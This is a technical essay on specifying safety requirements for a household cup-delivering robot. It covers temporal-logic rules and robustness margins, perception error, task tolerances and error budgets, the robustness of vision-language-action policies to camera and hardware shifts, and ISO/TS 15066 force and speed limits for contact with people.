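A designer can use this list to find gaps in an operating range. The table above covers the home and some of the physics, but it has no row for a second request arriving during a delivery, or for a person shouting "hurry up".

In the best example, someone asks the robot, Tony, to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught around the handle of a glass pitcher near the table's edge. The arm's path is clear, so a collision check finds no problem. When Tony lifts the lamp, the cord tightens and pulls the pitcher over the edge without the robot touching it. Recognising both objects correctly would not have prevented this.

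Tsai and colleagues say the robot has to maintain both *protection validity* and *protection viability*. Validity means that the constraints now in force still express the safety requirement, given the present scene and what happened earlier. Viability means that the robot still has a way to satisfy those constraints. In the lamp case, "Keep the arm away from the pitcher" is not a valid constraint because it leaves out the cord. The cup robot could lose viability if it noticed someone in its path too late, when even an emergency stop would throw water from a full cup.

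Validity also depends on what happened earlier. In another thought experiment, Tony wipes up paint with a dark cloth, someone interrupts the rinsing, and later Tony has to wipe a pale chair. A log entry reading "cleaned" doesn't show that the paint is gone, so Tsai and colleagues would keep the cloth out of use until the robot has checked it. The cup robot should likewise avoid any part of the floor where there has been a puddle until a camera or a person confirms that it is dry.

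The evidence for putting so much weight on validity is thin but relevant. Tsai and colleagues cite 30 trials of a four-legged robot that inferred its safety boundaries from camera images. The remaining failures came from misreading the situation or misplacing the boundary, not from failing to enforce a correct one.

The position also makes two large assumptions. The first is that nothing bypasses the safety mechanism, and the second is that the robot has enough information, time and control to act safely. In the lamp case, the main difficulty is getting enough information. Tsai and colleagues suggest that the robot look from another angle or ask the user, but this helps only if something prompts the robot to check the cord.

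### Can a list of hazards be complete?

One objection is that nobody can list everything that might go wrong in a home, so a robot that follows a list would avoid only the hazards its designers thought of. Sinha and colleagues call it infeasible to enumerate the common-sense constraints a general-purpose robot needs, such as not handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old and not leaving a blanket on a space heater.

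The designer can avoid part of this problem by listing harmful outcomes instead of hazards. "Do not break glassware" covers the pitcher even if nobody thought about lamp cords, and a list of outcomes can be fairly short. But the robot still has to recognise the countless ways of reaching each outcome. This moves much of the difficulty from the designer's document to the robot's perception, which can at least be tested. Tsai and colleagues propose paired trials that change only the route of the cord, keeping the request, lamp and pitcher the same, to see whether the robot behaves differently.

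Another approach attaches rules to properties instead of particular objects. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), a set of safety tests for simulated robots, has a catalogue that links 262 kinds of object and fixture to 60 properties, such as "fragile". A rule about fragile things then applies to every fragile entry, including ones added later. This would not help with the lamp, because the tangle is not a property of the lamp or the pitcher.

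The designer can also leave a known hazard out of the operating range, as the table does with cables. This works for a robot that only carries cups, but for a general household robot, each further exclusion would rule out more homes until hardly any qualified.

The objection shows that no such list can be called complete, and Tsai and colleagues don't claim that theirs is. They say that handling all their sources of change would not guarantee safety in every home. The objection also exposes a difficulty with the term "open-world", because no finite number of trials can show that a protection holds in every unseen situation. A maker can defend the narrower claim that its robot avoided the listed outcomes in a stated number of trials under conditions it had not trained on. To make that claim, the maker still needs a list, even an incomplete one, to say what the trials tested.

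### From a sentence to a checkable rule

People can disagree about when an English sentence applies, and software can't check one directly. *Temporal logic* is a formal language for requirements about events over time. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, explain that it starts with statements that are either true or false at each moment, such as "the robot grips the cup". The designer joins them with "and", "or" and "not", and with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The rule about letting go of the cup becomes:

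always ( gripped → ( gripped until supported ) )

The arrow means "if … then". The standard "until" also requires the second event to happen, so a trial that ends with the arm holding the cup in mid-air breaks the rule. That suits the cup robot, which must put its load down even when it abandons the task.

Huang and colleagues convert each such rule into a small state machine that software updates 20 times per simulated second. For their rule on stable grasps, monitoring starts when the gripper takes hold of something and continues until release. If the grip becomes unstable before release, the software records a violation and resumes monitoring once the robot recovers. It can therefore count repeated violations and time each one. It can also check the order of events. *MANIGUARD* (2026) notes that several recent test sets have limited support for such checks because they mostly assess each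 moment separately.

Writing correct formulas takes expertise. In *STeP* (2026), an AI agent translates ordinary instructions into formal rules for each part of a task, and a conventional controller carries them out. A robot maker using such a tool for safety requirements would still need a person to check the translation, because a robot can follow a wrong formula exactly and still violate the intended requirement.

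A true-or-false rule also treats a cup tilted by 14.9 degrees the same as one tilted by 2. *Signal temporal logic* works with measured quantities and produces a number called robustness. The number is positive if the robot kept the rule and negative if it broke it, and its size gives the distance from the limit. "And" and "always" take the smallest of the values they combine, while "or" and "eventually" take the largest. *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals* (2026) gives the example of reaching a goal within five seconds while staying in a safe region. The robot's score is the smaller of its best value for reaching the goal in that time and its worst value for staying safe.

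### The margin for one delivery

Suppose the cup must stay under 15 degrees of tilt whenever a person is within one metre. In other words, at every moment either the person is more than a metre away or the tilt is under 15 degrees. "Every moment" calls for a minimum over time and "or" for a maximum, so with distance d in metres and tilt in degrees:

margin = minimum over time of max( (d − 1)/1, (15 − tilt)/15 )

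Dividing by one metre and by 15 degrees removes the units, so that the two terms can be compared. Four moments from an imagined delivery show how it works:

| Moment | d (m) | Tilt (degrees) | Distance term | Tilt term | Larger term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the kitchen | 3.0 | 20 | 2.0 | −0.33 | 2.0 |
| Approaching the chair | 1.3 | 17 | 0.3 | −0.13 | 0.3 |
| Turning beside the chair | 0.6 | 12 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
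| Lowering the cup | 0.5 | 6 | −0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The smallest value in the last column is 0.2, so that is the margin for the whole delivery. It comes from the turn beside the chair, where the robot was 3 degrees below the 15-degree tilt limit. The approach was nearly as close to a violation, because the tilt was already over 15 degrees and the robot would have broken the rule if the person had leaned 30 centimetres nearer.

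The score depends on the scaling. If the designer divided the tilt term by 30 degrees instead of 15, the same delivery would score 0.1, so margins are comparable only between tests that use the same formula. The formula also measures how close the delivery came to breaking the rule, not how close it came to spilling the water.

### When perception is wrong

The formula needs the true distance and tilt, but the robot has only estimates. It can usually estimate tilt quite well from its joint angles or a motion sensor. The distance to a person often comes from a camera and a neural network, and that estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose the cup tilts by 18 degrees with a person 0.6 metres away, but the robot estimates the distance as 1.1 metres. The computed margin is 0.1, which is a pass, but the true margin is −0.2. If the network fails to detect the person and nobody else is near, the rule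 never takes effect and the log shows a pass with a wide margin.

Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by working in simulation. Their monitor reads exact positions, speeds and contacts from the simulator. The policies under test never see this data, so the monitor is good for comparing them. They tested seven policies on kitchen and tabletop tasks, running each policy 50 times per task. In the kitchen tasks, each policy broke at least one rule in 29% to 42% of its runs, and some of those runs completed the task. In a separate comparison, better training raised one model's success rate from 17.8% to 54.7%, but the model still broke a rule about five times per hundred occasions when one applied.

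Huang and colleagues also checked the monitor against human judgement. A reviewer examined all 81 violations it had flagged in recordings of people operating the robots, along with 19 cases it had passed, and agreed with it every time. The reviewer could see the original video and a reconstruction from the simulator's exact data, so the audit supports the rules but doesn't show how the monitor would perform with a real robot's cameras. They acknowledge that a version for real robots would depend on noisy sensors, and that someone would have to measure how much less reliable it would be.

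In laboratory trials, the maker of the cup robot can track the person and the cup with separate instruments, then compare the true margin with the one the robot computes. If the robot's distance estimates are off by up to 0.3 metres, the maker can apply the tilt limit from 1.3 metres instead of 1. Tumova and colleagues describe rules that make a robot slow down whenever its estimate of its own position is too uncertain. A similar rule could cover the distance to people, but it would not catch a wrong estimate that the network reports with low uncertainty. Software that filters the robot's commands during use would also miss the error if it relied on the same estimate.

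A safer wording would keep the tilt under 15 degrees unless the robot has confirmed that nobody is within a metre. This follows Tsai and colleagues' advice to treat unresolved facts as unknown, not as safe. For a cup of water, the designer can apply the limit throughout the trip. The robot may have to move a little more slowly, but the rule then depends only on the tilt measurement. The rule against rolling onto someone's foot can't be simplified this way, because the robot has to detect the foot.

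## Setting task tolerances and dividing the error budget

The success criterion limits the cup's final position, the delivery time and the water lost on the way. Two testers could still score the same delivery differently, because the criterion doesn't specify which part of the cup to measure from or when to measure. The table below adds those details and a limit on the angle of a mug's handle. The figures are again illustrative.

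| Quantity | Limit | Measurement | Reason for the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 5 cm | From the chosen spot to the centre of the cup's base, after the arm has withdrawn | The person can reach the cup, and it stands clear of the table's edge |
| Angle | 45° | Between the handle and the direction of the person's better hand | The person can take the handle without twisting their wrist |
| Time | 180 s | From the end of the request to the release of the cup | The longest drive takes 60 s, which leaves 120 s for grasping and placing |
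| Spillage | 10% of the water | Weight of the cup before and after the trip | The person still gets a proper drink |

The position limit depends on where the robot is placing the cup. Figure's *Helix Loads the Dishwasher* describes the tolerance in a dishwasher rack as centimetre-scale, so a robot that places cups accurately enough for a side table may be far too inaccurate to load a rack.

The timing of the measurement matters too. Hara and Suzuki (2026), in *Supervise What Decides Success*, count a simulated trial as a success if the robot meets the conditions at any one of up to 50 steps. That suits a test of motion planning, but a cup robot could pass by putting the cup in the right place, even if it then knocked the cup over as its arm withdrew. Other conditions have to hold throughout. To pass the jelly-handling task in *LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026), a robot must lift the jelly, return it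 and release it without damaging it at any point. Similarly, weighing the cup detects water spilled anywhere on the route, but the tester still has to look at the floor because scales can't show where the water went.

The time limit also affects how many attempts the robot gets. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, distinguishes 90% success with retries from 90% success on the first attempt. A robot that grasped the cup in 54% of independent attempts would succeed within three attempts 90% of the time, but it could knock the cup over on each miss. *HyperSim* (2026) reports first-attempt success and success within three attempts separately, and a test record for the cup robot should do the same.

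### How much the limit changes the score

If a tolerance is too loose, a trial can count as a success even though the robot hasn't done the task. Hara and Suzuki tested a learned planner on stacking cubes and putting a pod into a coffee machine. The object had to end up within 4 centimetres of its goal and the robot's hand within 2. When the hand's limit was also 4 centimetres, many trials counted as successes before the robot had moved. Such trials were rare with the 2-centimetre limit, and the planner succeeded in 30.1% of stacking trials and 34.0% of coffee machine trials.

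In *SPECOLA*, Mensah and Kress-Gazit (2026) present a tool that uses signal temporal logic to record the margin by which each simulated run passes or fails. A success rate leaves out this margin, so a run that barely passes counts the same as one that passes easily. Suppose a mug must stand within 30 millimetres of the centre of a plate, and a robot exceeds that limit five times, each time by less than 4 millimetres. From the count alone, a reader might think the robot had dropped the mug five times, but most people at the table would probably accept all five placements, and with a limit of 34 millimetres all five would pass.

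The exact value of some limits hardly affects the results. *ManipScope* (2026) checks whether a robot first makes contact with the correct object, and ignores contacts below a set force. Raising that force from 0.1 to 1 newton changed each system's score by at most 3 in 35. Some scores went up, because a light brush against the wrong object may no longer count as contact.

A maker can find out how sensitive its robot's success rate is to the chosen limit by plotting success against tolerance, as *PhysiCalWorld* (2026) does for a simulated arm and a sliding puck. If the cup robot scored 90% with a 5-centimetre limit and 88% with a 3-centimetre one, most of its placements would be well within the 5-centimetre limit. If the second figure were 40%, half of its placements would be between 3 and 5 centimetres off, and a slightly worse camera could push many of them over the limit. *VT-Bridge* (2026)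 reports success by a loose criterion, making the intended contact, as well as by the strict one of finishing the task. Suppose the cup robot closed its fingers around the cup in 90 of 100 trials and delivered it in 72. The other 18 trials would have failed after the grasp, so the designer would know to work on carrying and placing.

The limit should come from what the person needs, and the maker should set it before the trials, as Figure did for Helix 2.5.

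### An error budget for the grasp

An *error budget* divides the permitted error among the parts of the robot that contribute to it. For example, a gripper that opens to 85 millimetres leaves 7.5 millimetres on each side of a 70-millimetre cup. If the hand is off-centre by more than that, a finger hits the cup.

Suppose the error has three sources: the estimate of the cup's position, the choice of where to put the hand, and the arm's accuracy in getting there. Their standard deviations, which measure typical scatter around the average, are 2, 3 and 1.5 millimetres. If the errors are independent, their squares add:

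σ = √(2² + 3² + 1.5²) = √15.25 ≈ 3.9 mm

The 7.5-millimetre clearance is about 1.92 times this combined standard deviation. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about 5.5% of grasps miss. The same calculation gives the other rows below.

| Gripper opening | Cup width | Clearance on each side | Camera shift | Grasps that miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 mm | 70 mm | 7.5 mm | None | 5.5% |
| 85 mm | 60 mm | 12.5 mm | None | 0.1% |
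| 85 mm | 70 mm | 7.5 mm | 5 mm | 26% |
| 110 mm | 90 mm | 10 mm | None | 1% |
| 110 mm | 90 mm | 10 mm | 5 mm | 10% |

A knocked camera has such a large effect because it shifts every grasp in the same direction. Random errors fall on both sides, but a constant 5-millimetre shift leaves only 2.5 millimetres of clearance on one side of the 70-millimetre cup.

The designer can also use the budget to decide what to improve. Halving the 3-millimetre error cuts the misses around the 70-millimetre cup from 5.5% to 1%, while halving the 1.5-millimetre error, perhaps by buying a more expensive arm, cuts them only to about 4%.

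### Where the arithmetic fails for a learned policy

This calculation suits a robot that locates the cup once, plans a motion and carries it out. A learned policy may contain no separate estimate of the cup's position to which a designer could assign 2 millimetres of error. It also receives new images as it moves. In *RobotUse* (2026), an AI agent controlling an arm measured a 27-millimetre offset while reaching for a box of butter, and shifted the gripper by 20 millimetres before closing it. The budget would treat a 27-millimetre error as a certain miss, but success depends on the error that remains when the fingers close, which may be much smaller than the error at the start.

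The errors are unlikely to be independent, either, because one network both interprets the image and chooses the motion. A clear plastic cup, for example, can cause errors in both. If the 2- and 3-millimetre errors had a correlation of 0.5, the combined standard deviation would rise to 4.6 millimetres and the miss rate to about 10%. Retrying would also help less, because the same cup could cause the same errors again.

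Reducing one error doesn't always improve the result. When Hara and Suzuki trained their model on the hand's position, the median error in reading that position from the model's internal state fell from 3.2 to 0.14 centimetres. But training on the hand's position alone did not raise the model's success at stacking.

Small changes in the image can also cause disproportionately large drops in success. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) moved the camera in 1,000 simulated cases before a policy called X-VLA started work, and its success rate fell from 68.2% to 1.3%. With a quarter of that shift, the rate was 36.0%. The error budget is still useful for choosing a gripper or spotting an impossible requirement, but the designer has to measure how the policy responds to displaced hardware.

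### How far the hardware can move

*LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well nine vision-language-action models cope with changes to the robot's hardware and set-up. It kept the tasks the same, using the standard LIBERO set of simulated tabletop tasks, and altered the hardware and set-up in eleven ways, each at five levels of severity. Across the eight models that attempted all the tasks, success was 93.2% with the normal set-up, 91.4% at the mildest level, 76.7% at the middle level and 50.9% at the harshest. Only the mildest level kept success within 5% of normal.

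| Change | Mildest level | Middle level | Success at the middle level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main camera moved around the work area | 5° of arc, 5% nearer or farther | 20° of arc, 20% nearer or farther | 44.8% |
| Main camera turned in place | 2° | 10° | 59.6% |
| Robot's base moved and turned | 1 cm and 2° | 5 cm and 10° | 69.2% |
| Commands rotated by a camera-to-arm calibration error | 2° | 10° | 75.2% |
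| Table raised or lowered | 1 cm | 4 cm | 84.6% |
| Wrist camera twisted and slid on its mount | 1° and 2 mm | 4° and 10 mm | 89.0% |

The order depends partly on the sizes of the changes that Cui and colleagues chose. A 20-degree camera move and a 4-centimetre change in table height have no common scale, so the results can't establish that cameras are inherently more delicate than bases.

Policies also differ widely in ways the averages don't show. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 succeeded at least 80% of the time with the main camera moved by 10 degrees, or with the base moved by 5 centimetres. X-VLA tolerated a base shift of 10 centimetres but missed the 80% mark at the mildest camera move, 5 degrees. That camera move cut its success from 97.8% to 37.6% on one set of tasks but made almost no difference on another (98.4% against 98.2%). A maker therefore can't copy a tolerance from another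 policy, or even from the same policy on another task.

Most of the policies seem to judge the hand's position from the images, since errors in the position reported to them did not change the average success rate. Cui and colleagues then fed 2-centimetre errors to the arm's controller, so that the arm itself moved wrongly. One policy, OpenVLA-OFT, succeeded in 47% of those runs, against 96% when only the reported position was wrong. Errors below 5 millimetres did not lower its success rate.

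This may explain why turning the camera does less harm than the geometry would lead one to expect. A 5-degree turn can shift the apparent position of a cup a metre away by several centimetres, yet OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 93% of the time. The hand and the cup shift together in the image, so the policy can still move the hand to the cup.

Even a well-centred grasp may not hold. In a task that involved putting a mug in a microwave, no model succeeded more than twice in 22 runs with the largest of the oversized gripper pads. The fingers closed on the mug, but it fell on the way to the microwave.

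These results all come from simulations of one type of arm, with one change made at a time. A household robot may have a slightly turned camera, a misaligned base and a worn gripper all at once.

### When the arm doesn't follow the command

An arm can also miss when every part is correctly installed. *Taming VLAs Under Robot Execution Errors* (Lee, Baek et al., 2026) introduces RoboStress, a simulated test that adds friction, play in the gears, flexing joints and errors in supporting the arm's weight. π0.5 succeeded in 97.0% of runs without these effects and in 49.1% on average across seven scenarios. Its success rate was 44.1% with a heavy load and 29.5% with wear in every joint, but 83.4% when only the play in the gears grew, as it might when an arm warms up.

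In the wear scenarios, the play reaches about 0.75 degrees either way at the larger joints. At 60 centimetres from the joint, that moves the hand by about 8 millimetres, more than the whole clearance around the 70-millimetre cup. This play is also fifteen times the value Lee and colleagues treat as normal, so the scenarios represent severe wear.

The physical arms give a better idea of ordinary use. The average gap between commanded and measured motion was 32.9% of the command on a new arm and 35.0% on an arm with a year's use, so most of the mismatch was there from the start. π0.5 succeeded in 43% of trials on both arms.

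Lee and colleagues reduced its effect by letting the policy adjust during use. Their software compares each command with the motion measured at the joints, then updates a small set of added parameters so that later commands allow for the difference. Success rose from 43% to 76% on the new arm and to 74% on the older one, over 100 trials each. In simulation, success rose much less, from 49.1% to 56.6%. A simpler correction, which subtracted the average recent error from the next commands, nearly halved the success rate of an older model, π0.

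In a household product, this method makes the policy gradually diverge from the one the maker tested, so the maker would find it hard to argue that the robot has no "self-evolving behaviour" under the EU Machinery Regulation.

### Widening the tolerance for cameras

Other methods make the policy less dependent on the camera's position. *VersaCamVLA* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the policy each camera's position, direction and lens properties along with its image. An added network, trained by predicting what each camera would see, condenses any number of these views into a fixed-size summary. On 16 simulated tasks, moving the cameras to new positions lowered this policy's success rate by 0.8 percentage points (53.4% to 52.6%). π0.5, with the same number of cameras, lost 16.0 points (48.9% to 32.9%). On a real robot, π0.5 fell from 42% to 13% while VersaCamVLA went from 53% to 58%,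 though 60 runs per condition are too few to conclude that it improved.

VersaCamVLA needs only rough measurements of where the cameras are. Random errors with a standard deviation of 20 millimetres and 2 degrees along each axis lower performance by 0.4 points, and errors of 50 millimetres and 5 degrees lower it by 2.2. A camera can therefore move a long way if the robot is given its approximate new position. The larger problem for a cup robot is that the policy fails in nearly half the simulated trials even with the cameras in their usual places.

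Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, train a policy to handle a moved camera without using camera measurements. They train on pairs of images that show the same moment from the usual camera position and a different one, and penalise the policy for choosing different motions. A policy trained with one fixed camera scored 91.1% with the camera in its usual position and 16.8% with it moved. Training on the paired images raised the moved-camera score to 79.8%, and adding the penalty raised it to 87.2%, so most of the gain came from the more varied images. The team hid the wrist camera throughout, so a robot that has one might lose less to begin with. On a real robot, with a camera position absent from training, the method raised success from 53.3% to 74.4%.

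*From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026) demonstrates a policy that works while a person holds and moves the camera. The policy's remaining failures come mainly from objects at the edge of the view, movements beyond the arm's reach, and the arm blocking the camera. Tolerance to viewpoint changes doesn't help if the cup is out of view, so the installer still has to check that the camera covers the whole counter.

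Training of this kind also helps only with the changes it includes. Cui and colleagues compared OpenVLA-OFT with a version trained on altered views from the main camera. When that camera was moved, the success rate averaged over all five levels was 78.7% with the added training and 59.0% without it. For changes outside the training, including a displaced wrist camera, the two versions' success rates stayed within about 2 percentage points of each other.

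### An installation tolerance for the cup robot

The mildest level in LIBERO-RIG is a reasonable first guess at the point where the cup robot needs recalibration, since the average policy lost little performance at that level. The installer can then use half that amount as the installation tolerance and leave the other half for drift.

| Quantity | Limit at installation | Recalibrate above |
|---|---|---|
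| Direction of the main camera | 1° | 2° |
| Wrist camera on its mount | 0.5° and 1 mm | 1° and 2 mm |
| Camera-to-arm calibration | 1° | 2° |
| Base when parked at the counter | 0.5 cm and 1° | 1 cm and 2° |

For the last row, the robot can back away and park again. That row is the least certain, because the main camera in LIBERO-RIG stays still when the base moves, while the cup robot's camera moves with the base.

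The maker should test these limits before adopting them, because X-VLA's performance collapsed at the mildest camera move. The test should run the maker's own policy with the widest cup and all four quantities at their recalibration limits at the same time. If success drops by more than the maker allows, the limits should be tightened.

The robot can check itself at its charging dock, where guides hold the base in a fixed position. One printed marker sits on the dock and another on the gripper. The arm moves to a stored pose, and software compares the markers' positions in the main camera's image with a reference from installation. If both markers have shifted together, the camera has probably turned. If only the gripper's marker has shifted, that suggests a fault in the arm, and if only the dock's marker has shifted, that suggests the robot has docked crookedly. If the camera's 60-degree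 view spans 1,280 pixels, a one-degree turn moves a marker near the centre by about 19 pixels, which software can easily detect. The wrist camera can view the dock's marker from the same pose.

Lee and colleagues propose using external sensors to measure the arm's motion. Joint readings alone would be a poor substitute, because a sensor on the motor side of a gear can't detect play on the other side.

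After a failed check, a policy like VersaCamVLA could continue with the newly measured camera position. If the policy depends on a fixed view, someone has to turn the camera back, and the robot should decline to carry water until they do.

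## Setting limits on force, speed and stopping

A robot that puts a cup down 30 centimetres from someone's hand will sooner or later touch that person, so the requirements have to cover how hard the robot may press, how fast it may move near a person and how much room it needs to stop.

### Clamping and impact

In an *impact*, the robot strikes a part of the body that can move away, and the force rises and falls within a fraction of a second. In *clamping*, the robot presses the body against something that doesn't give, such as a table or the back of a chair. One collision can include both, for example when the arm knocks an elbow against an armrest and then pins it there. An arm that stops and holds its position after clamping someone keeps pressing, so the robot also has to back away.

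In 2025, ISO 10218-2 adopted unchanged the force limits from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that work beside people in factories. The specification treats a contact shorter than half a second as an impact and allows at least twice as much force as in clamping (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, 2026). It also limits pressure, because a narrow edge hurts more than a flat surface at the same force.

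### From a force limit to a speed limit

Nobody can measure the force of a collision before it happens, so the designer converts the force limit into a speed limit. Zanella and colleagues derive the conversion from a simple model. The robot has mass m_R and the body part has mass m_H, and the flesh between them acts as a spring of stiffness k. The force peaks when the spring is most compressed, at which point robot and body part are moving at the same speed. If the robot arrives at speed v and the person is still, the kinetic energy that has gone into the spring by then is ½μv², where μ is the *reduced mass*:

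μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H)

A spring compressed until it pushes back with force F stores energy F²/2k. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest permitted speed:

v = F / √(μk)

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) lists a clamping limit of 140 newtons for the chest, a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre and an effective mass of 40 kilograms. The impact limit is twice the clamping limit, or 280 newtons. With a robot mass of 5 kilograms, the reduced mass μ is 4.44 kilograms, and the permitted speed is 280 / √(4.44 × 25,000), or about 0.84 metres per second. The permitted speed is proportional to the force limit, so halving the limit halves the speed to 0.42 metres per second.

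The same calculation gives very different speeds for other parts of the body. The last column below uses twice the clamping limit, except for the face, where the limit stays at 65 newtons as a precaution.

| Body region | Clamping limit | Stiffness | Effective mass | Highest impact speed, 5 kg robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 1.40 m/s |
| Lower arms and wrists | 160 N | 40 N/mm | 2 kg | 1.34 m/s |
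| Thighs and knees | 220 N | 50 N/mm | 75 kg | 0.91 m/s |
| Chest | 140 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.84 m/s |
| Face | 65 N | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg | 0.16 m/s |

The acceptable speed for contact with a person's hand as they reach for the cup is about nine times the acceptable speed for contact with their face. Keeping the robot's arm below chest height makes contact with the face less likely, but the person can still lean down to look at the cup. If the robot can't reliably detect this, the designer should use the limit for the face whenever the arm could reach it.

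The specification gives a thigh an effective mass of 75 kilograms, although it weighs about 10, because the leg of a standing person can't recoil. A person sitting against a chair back can't recoil much either, and Zanella and colleagues recommend treating a trapped body part as infinitely heavy. For a 5-kilogram robot, this only lowers the permitted speed for chest contact from 0.84 to 0.79 metres per second. The chair can also turn the impact into clamping, and the 140-newton force limit for clamping has a larger effect, lowering the permitted speed to 0.40. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) likewise considers the two phases of a collision separately and uses the lower of the two speeds. It also adjusts the formula for a padded robot, which in one case raised the calculated speed from 0.26 to 0.35 metres per second.

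ISO/TS 15066 calculates the robot's own mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus the load. An arm with 8.6 kilograms of moving parts and a 0.7-kilogram cup counts as 5 kilograms. Zanella and colleagues warn that this rule is often too cautious but can underestimate the mass in some arm positions, which would make the calculated speed limit too high. A more exact method uses the arm's pose and the direction of the collision.

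The rule also fits wheeled robots poorly. When the base drives, the whole machine moves at the same speed, so there is no good reason to count only half its mass. If the cup robot weighs 40 kilograms and its arm is too stiff to fold on contact, the chest limit is 0.40 metres per second for a free impact and 0.14 for a person held in place by a chair. The planned driving speed of 0.25 is below the first limit but above the second. Slowing to 0.14 for the last metre would add about three seconds to the delivery, which would still fit easily within the three-minute limit.

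The designer must also limit the motors' force. The formula covers only the energy the robot brings to the collision, but the motors can keep pushing afterwards. A base moving at 0.05 metres per second could still press on a trapped leg with more than 140 newtons if its wheels have enough grip and power.

### Where the limits came from

Researchers at the University of Mainz measured when pressure begins to hurt at 29 points on the body in 100 healthy adults. According to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022), these results support only the ISO/TS 15066 pressure limits for clamping by a fairly narrow part of a robot. The limits for blunt contact and for impact came from estimates in earlier literature, and Behrens and colleagues call them preliminary.

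Their own study tested 112 people at 28 points on the body. For clamping, an operator turned a crank that pushed a pad into the point being tested at one millimetre per second, and the participant released it with a hand switch as soon as the pressure became slightly painful. For impact, a pendulum weighing 6.5 or 16.5 kilograms struck the same point at gradually increasing speeds until the participant reported pain. Participants wore sleep masks and headphones so they wouldn't tense up before a blow. Physicians excluded the neck muscle because a blow there could affect nerves that control essential functions.

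Men and women had different pain thresholds in some body regions. Behrens and colleagues therefore built a statistical model that calculates a limit for a chosen percentile of a group of both sexes, so a designer can decide what share of people the limit should protect from pain.

The percentile chosen for a force limit determines how many people a contact at that limit will hurt. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* describes the customary value for such limits as the third quartile of participants' pain thresholds, at which three quarters of them have already felt pain. In that study, pain began below the ISO/TS 15066 limits and reached the most participants could bear above them. Very few of those who reached that maximum had even minor bruising. A contact at these limits would therefore probably hurt many healthy adults but is unlikely to injure them.

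Some evidence supports the doubled limit for impacts. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* puts the typical pain threshold for an impact at about twice the threshold for clamping, although its own experiments covered only two points on the body.

### Older people, children and fragile skin

These limits were made for workers. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the standard that now contains them, excludes healthcare from its scope, so the maker of an assistive robot can use the limits only as a starting point. None of the studies above provides limits for children, frail older people or people with fragile skin.

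Pain may also be the wrong measure for some of these users. Thin skin can tear when something drags across it, even if the force is small, and a person with nerve damage may not feel an injury at all. Lowering the force limit helps prevent bruises and fractures but does less to prevent skin tears, so the designer should also round and pad the gripper and avoid sliding contact.

Changing only the mass in the formula gives a misleading speed limit for children. Reducing the effective mass of the chest from 40 to 15 kilograms raises the permitted speed from 0.84 to 0.91 metres per second, because a lighter body recoils more easily. This does not justify a higher speed near a child, since the force limit and the stiffness would also have to change, and the designer has no good data for either. A child's face may also be at the height of an adult's hands, where the robot is meant to make contact.

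Without data, designers can apply the clamping limit to every contact, use the limit for the most delicate body part within reach, or divide the limit by a safety factor. The maker should record that this factor is a judgement. For the cup robot, halving the chest's clamping limit to 70 newtons lowers the arm's speed limit to 0.20 metres per second when a person is against a chair back. The arm then takes two and a half seconds to cover the last half metre to the table. The delay matters very little when delivering a cup, so it makes sense to start with the lower limit and relax it only if better data become available.

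### A force threshold for dressing

Limits based on pain are far too high to guide a robot in assistive tasks that require continuous contact. In *Force-Constrained Visual Policy*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied a robot arm that pulls a sleeve over a person's arm. They chose a working threshold of 5.4 newtons, about a thirtieth of the clamping limit for the lower arm, based on the forces in earlier safe, successful trials. The trial ended if the measured force exceeded 15 newtons or the participant asked to stop.

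The robot's policy, trained in simulation, proposes movements based on observations of the sleeve and the arm. A second network predicts how much force each movement would put on the person. Simulators model the forces of stretched cloth badly, so Sun, Wang and colleagues trained this network on 264 real dressing trials with 11 people. At each step, the robot discards movements with a predicted force above 5.4 newtons and makes the remaining one that the policy rates highest. In about 4% of steps, every movement exceeded this limit, and the robot made the one with the lowest predicted force.

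In 240 further trials with ten new participants, the force-limited robot covered 81% of the arm's length on average, against 71% for each of two versions that did not predict force. The lower limit improved the dressing because the robot moved away from positions in which the sleeve would snag. It exceeded the force threshold by an average of 0.089 newtons, compared with 0.34 and 0.39 for the other versions.

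That average counts every moment when the force was below the threshold as zero excess, so it can hide short peaks. An excess of 5 newtons in one step out of 56 would produce the same figure. For a safety requirement, the maker should also report the highest force in each trial. Sun, Wang and colleagues attribute the excesses partly to prediction errors and suggest setting the threshold a little lower to allow for those errors. Their participants were aged 19 to 36 and held their arms still, so the study doesn't show that 5.4 newtons is comfortable or safe for an 85-year-old.

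### A breaking point for feeding

A feeding robot brings a spoon to the mouth, where a hard push could damage teeth or gums. Chang, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *Design of a Breakaway Utensil Attachment for Enhanced Safety in Robot-Assisted Feeding*, made a 3D-printed spoon holder that snaps if the robot pushes too hard. They aimed for a breaking force of 65 newtons, the ISO/TS 15066 limit for the face. So that the holder would also survive normal use, they set a minimum strength of 25 newtons, 2.5 times the force they measured while scooping uncooked black beans, a demanding food.

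A slot in the holder determines where it breaks. Chang and colleagues dropped holders onto a force sensor from increasing heights to find the breaking force. The chosen design had a slot one millimetre deep and walls three printed layers thick. It survived all three drops from 4.2 centimetres, with an average peak force of 63.2 newtons, and broke in all three drops from 4.6 centimetres. At 4.4 centimetres, two holders broke and one survived a peak force of 65.0 newtons.

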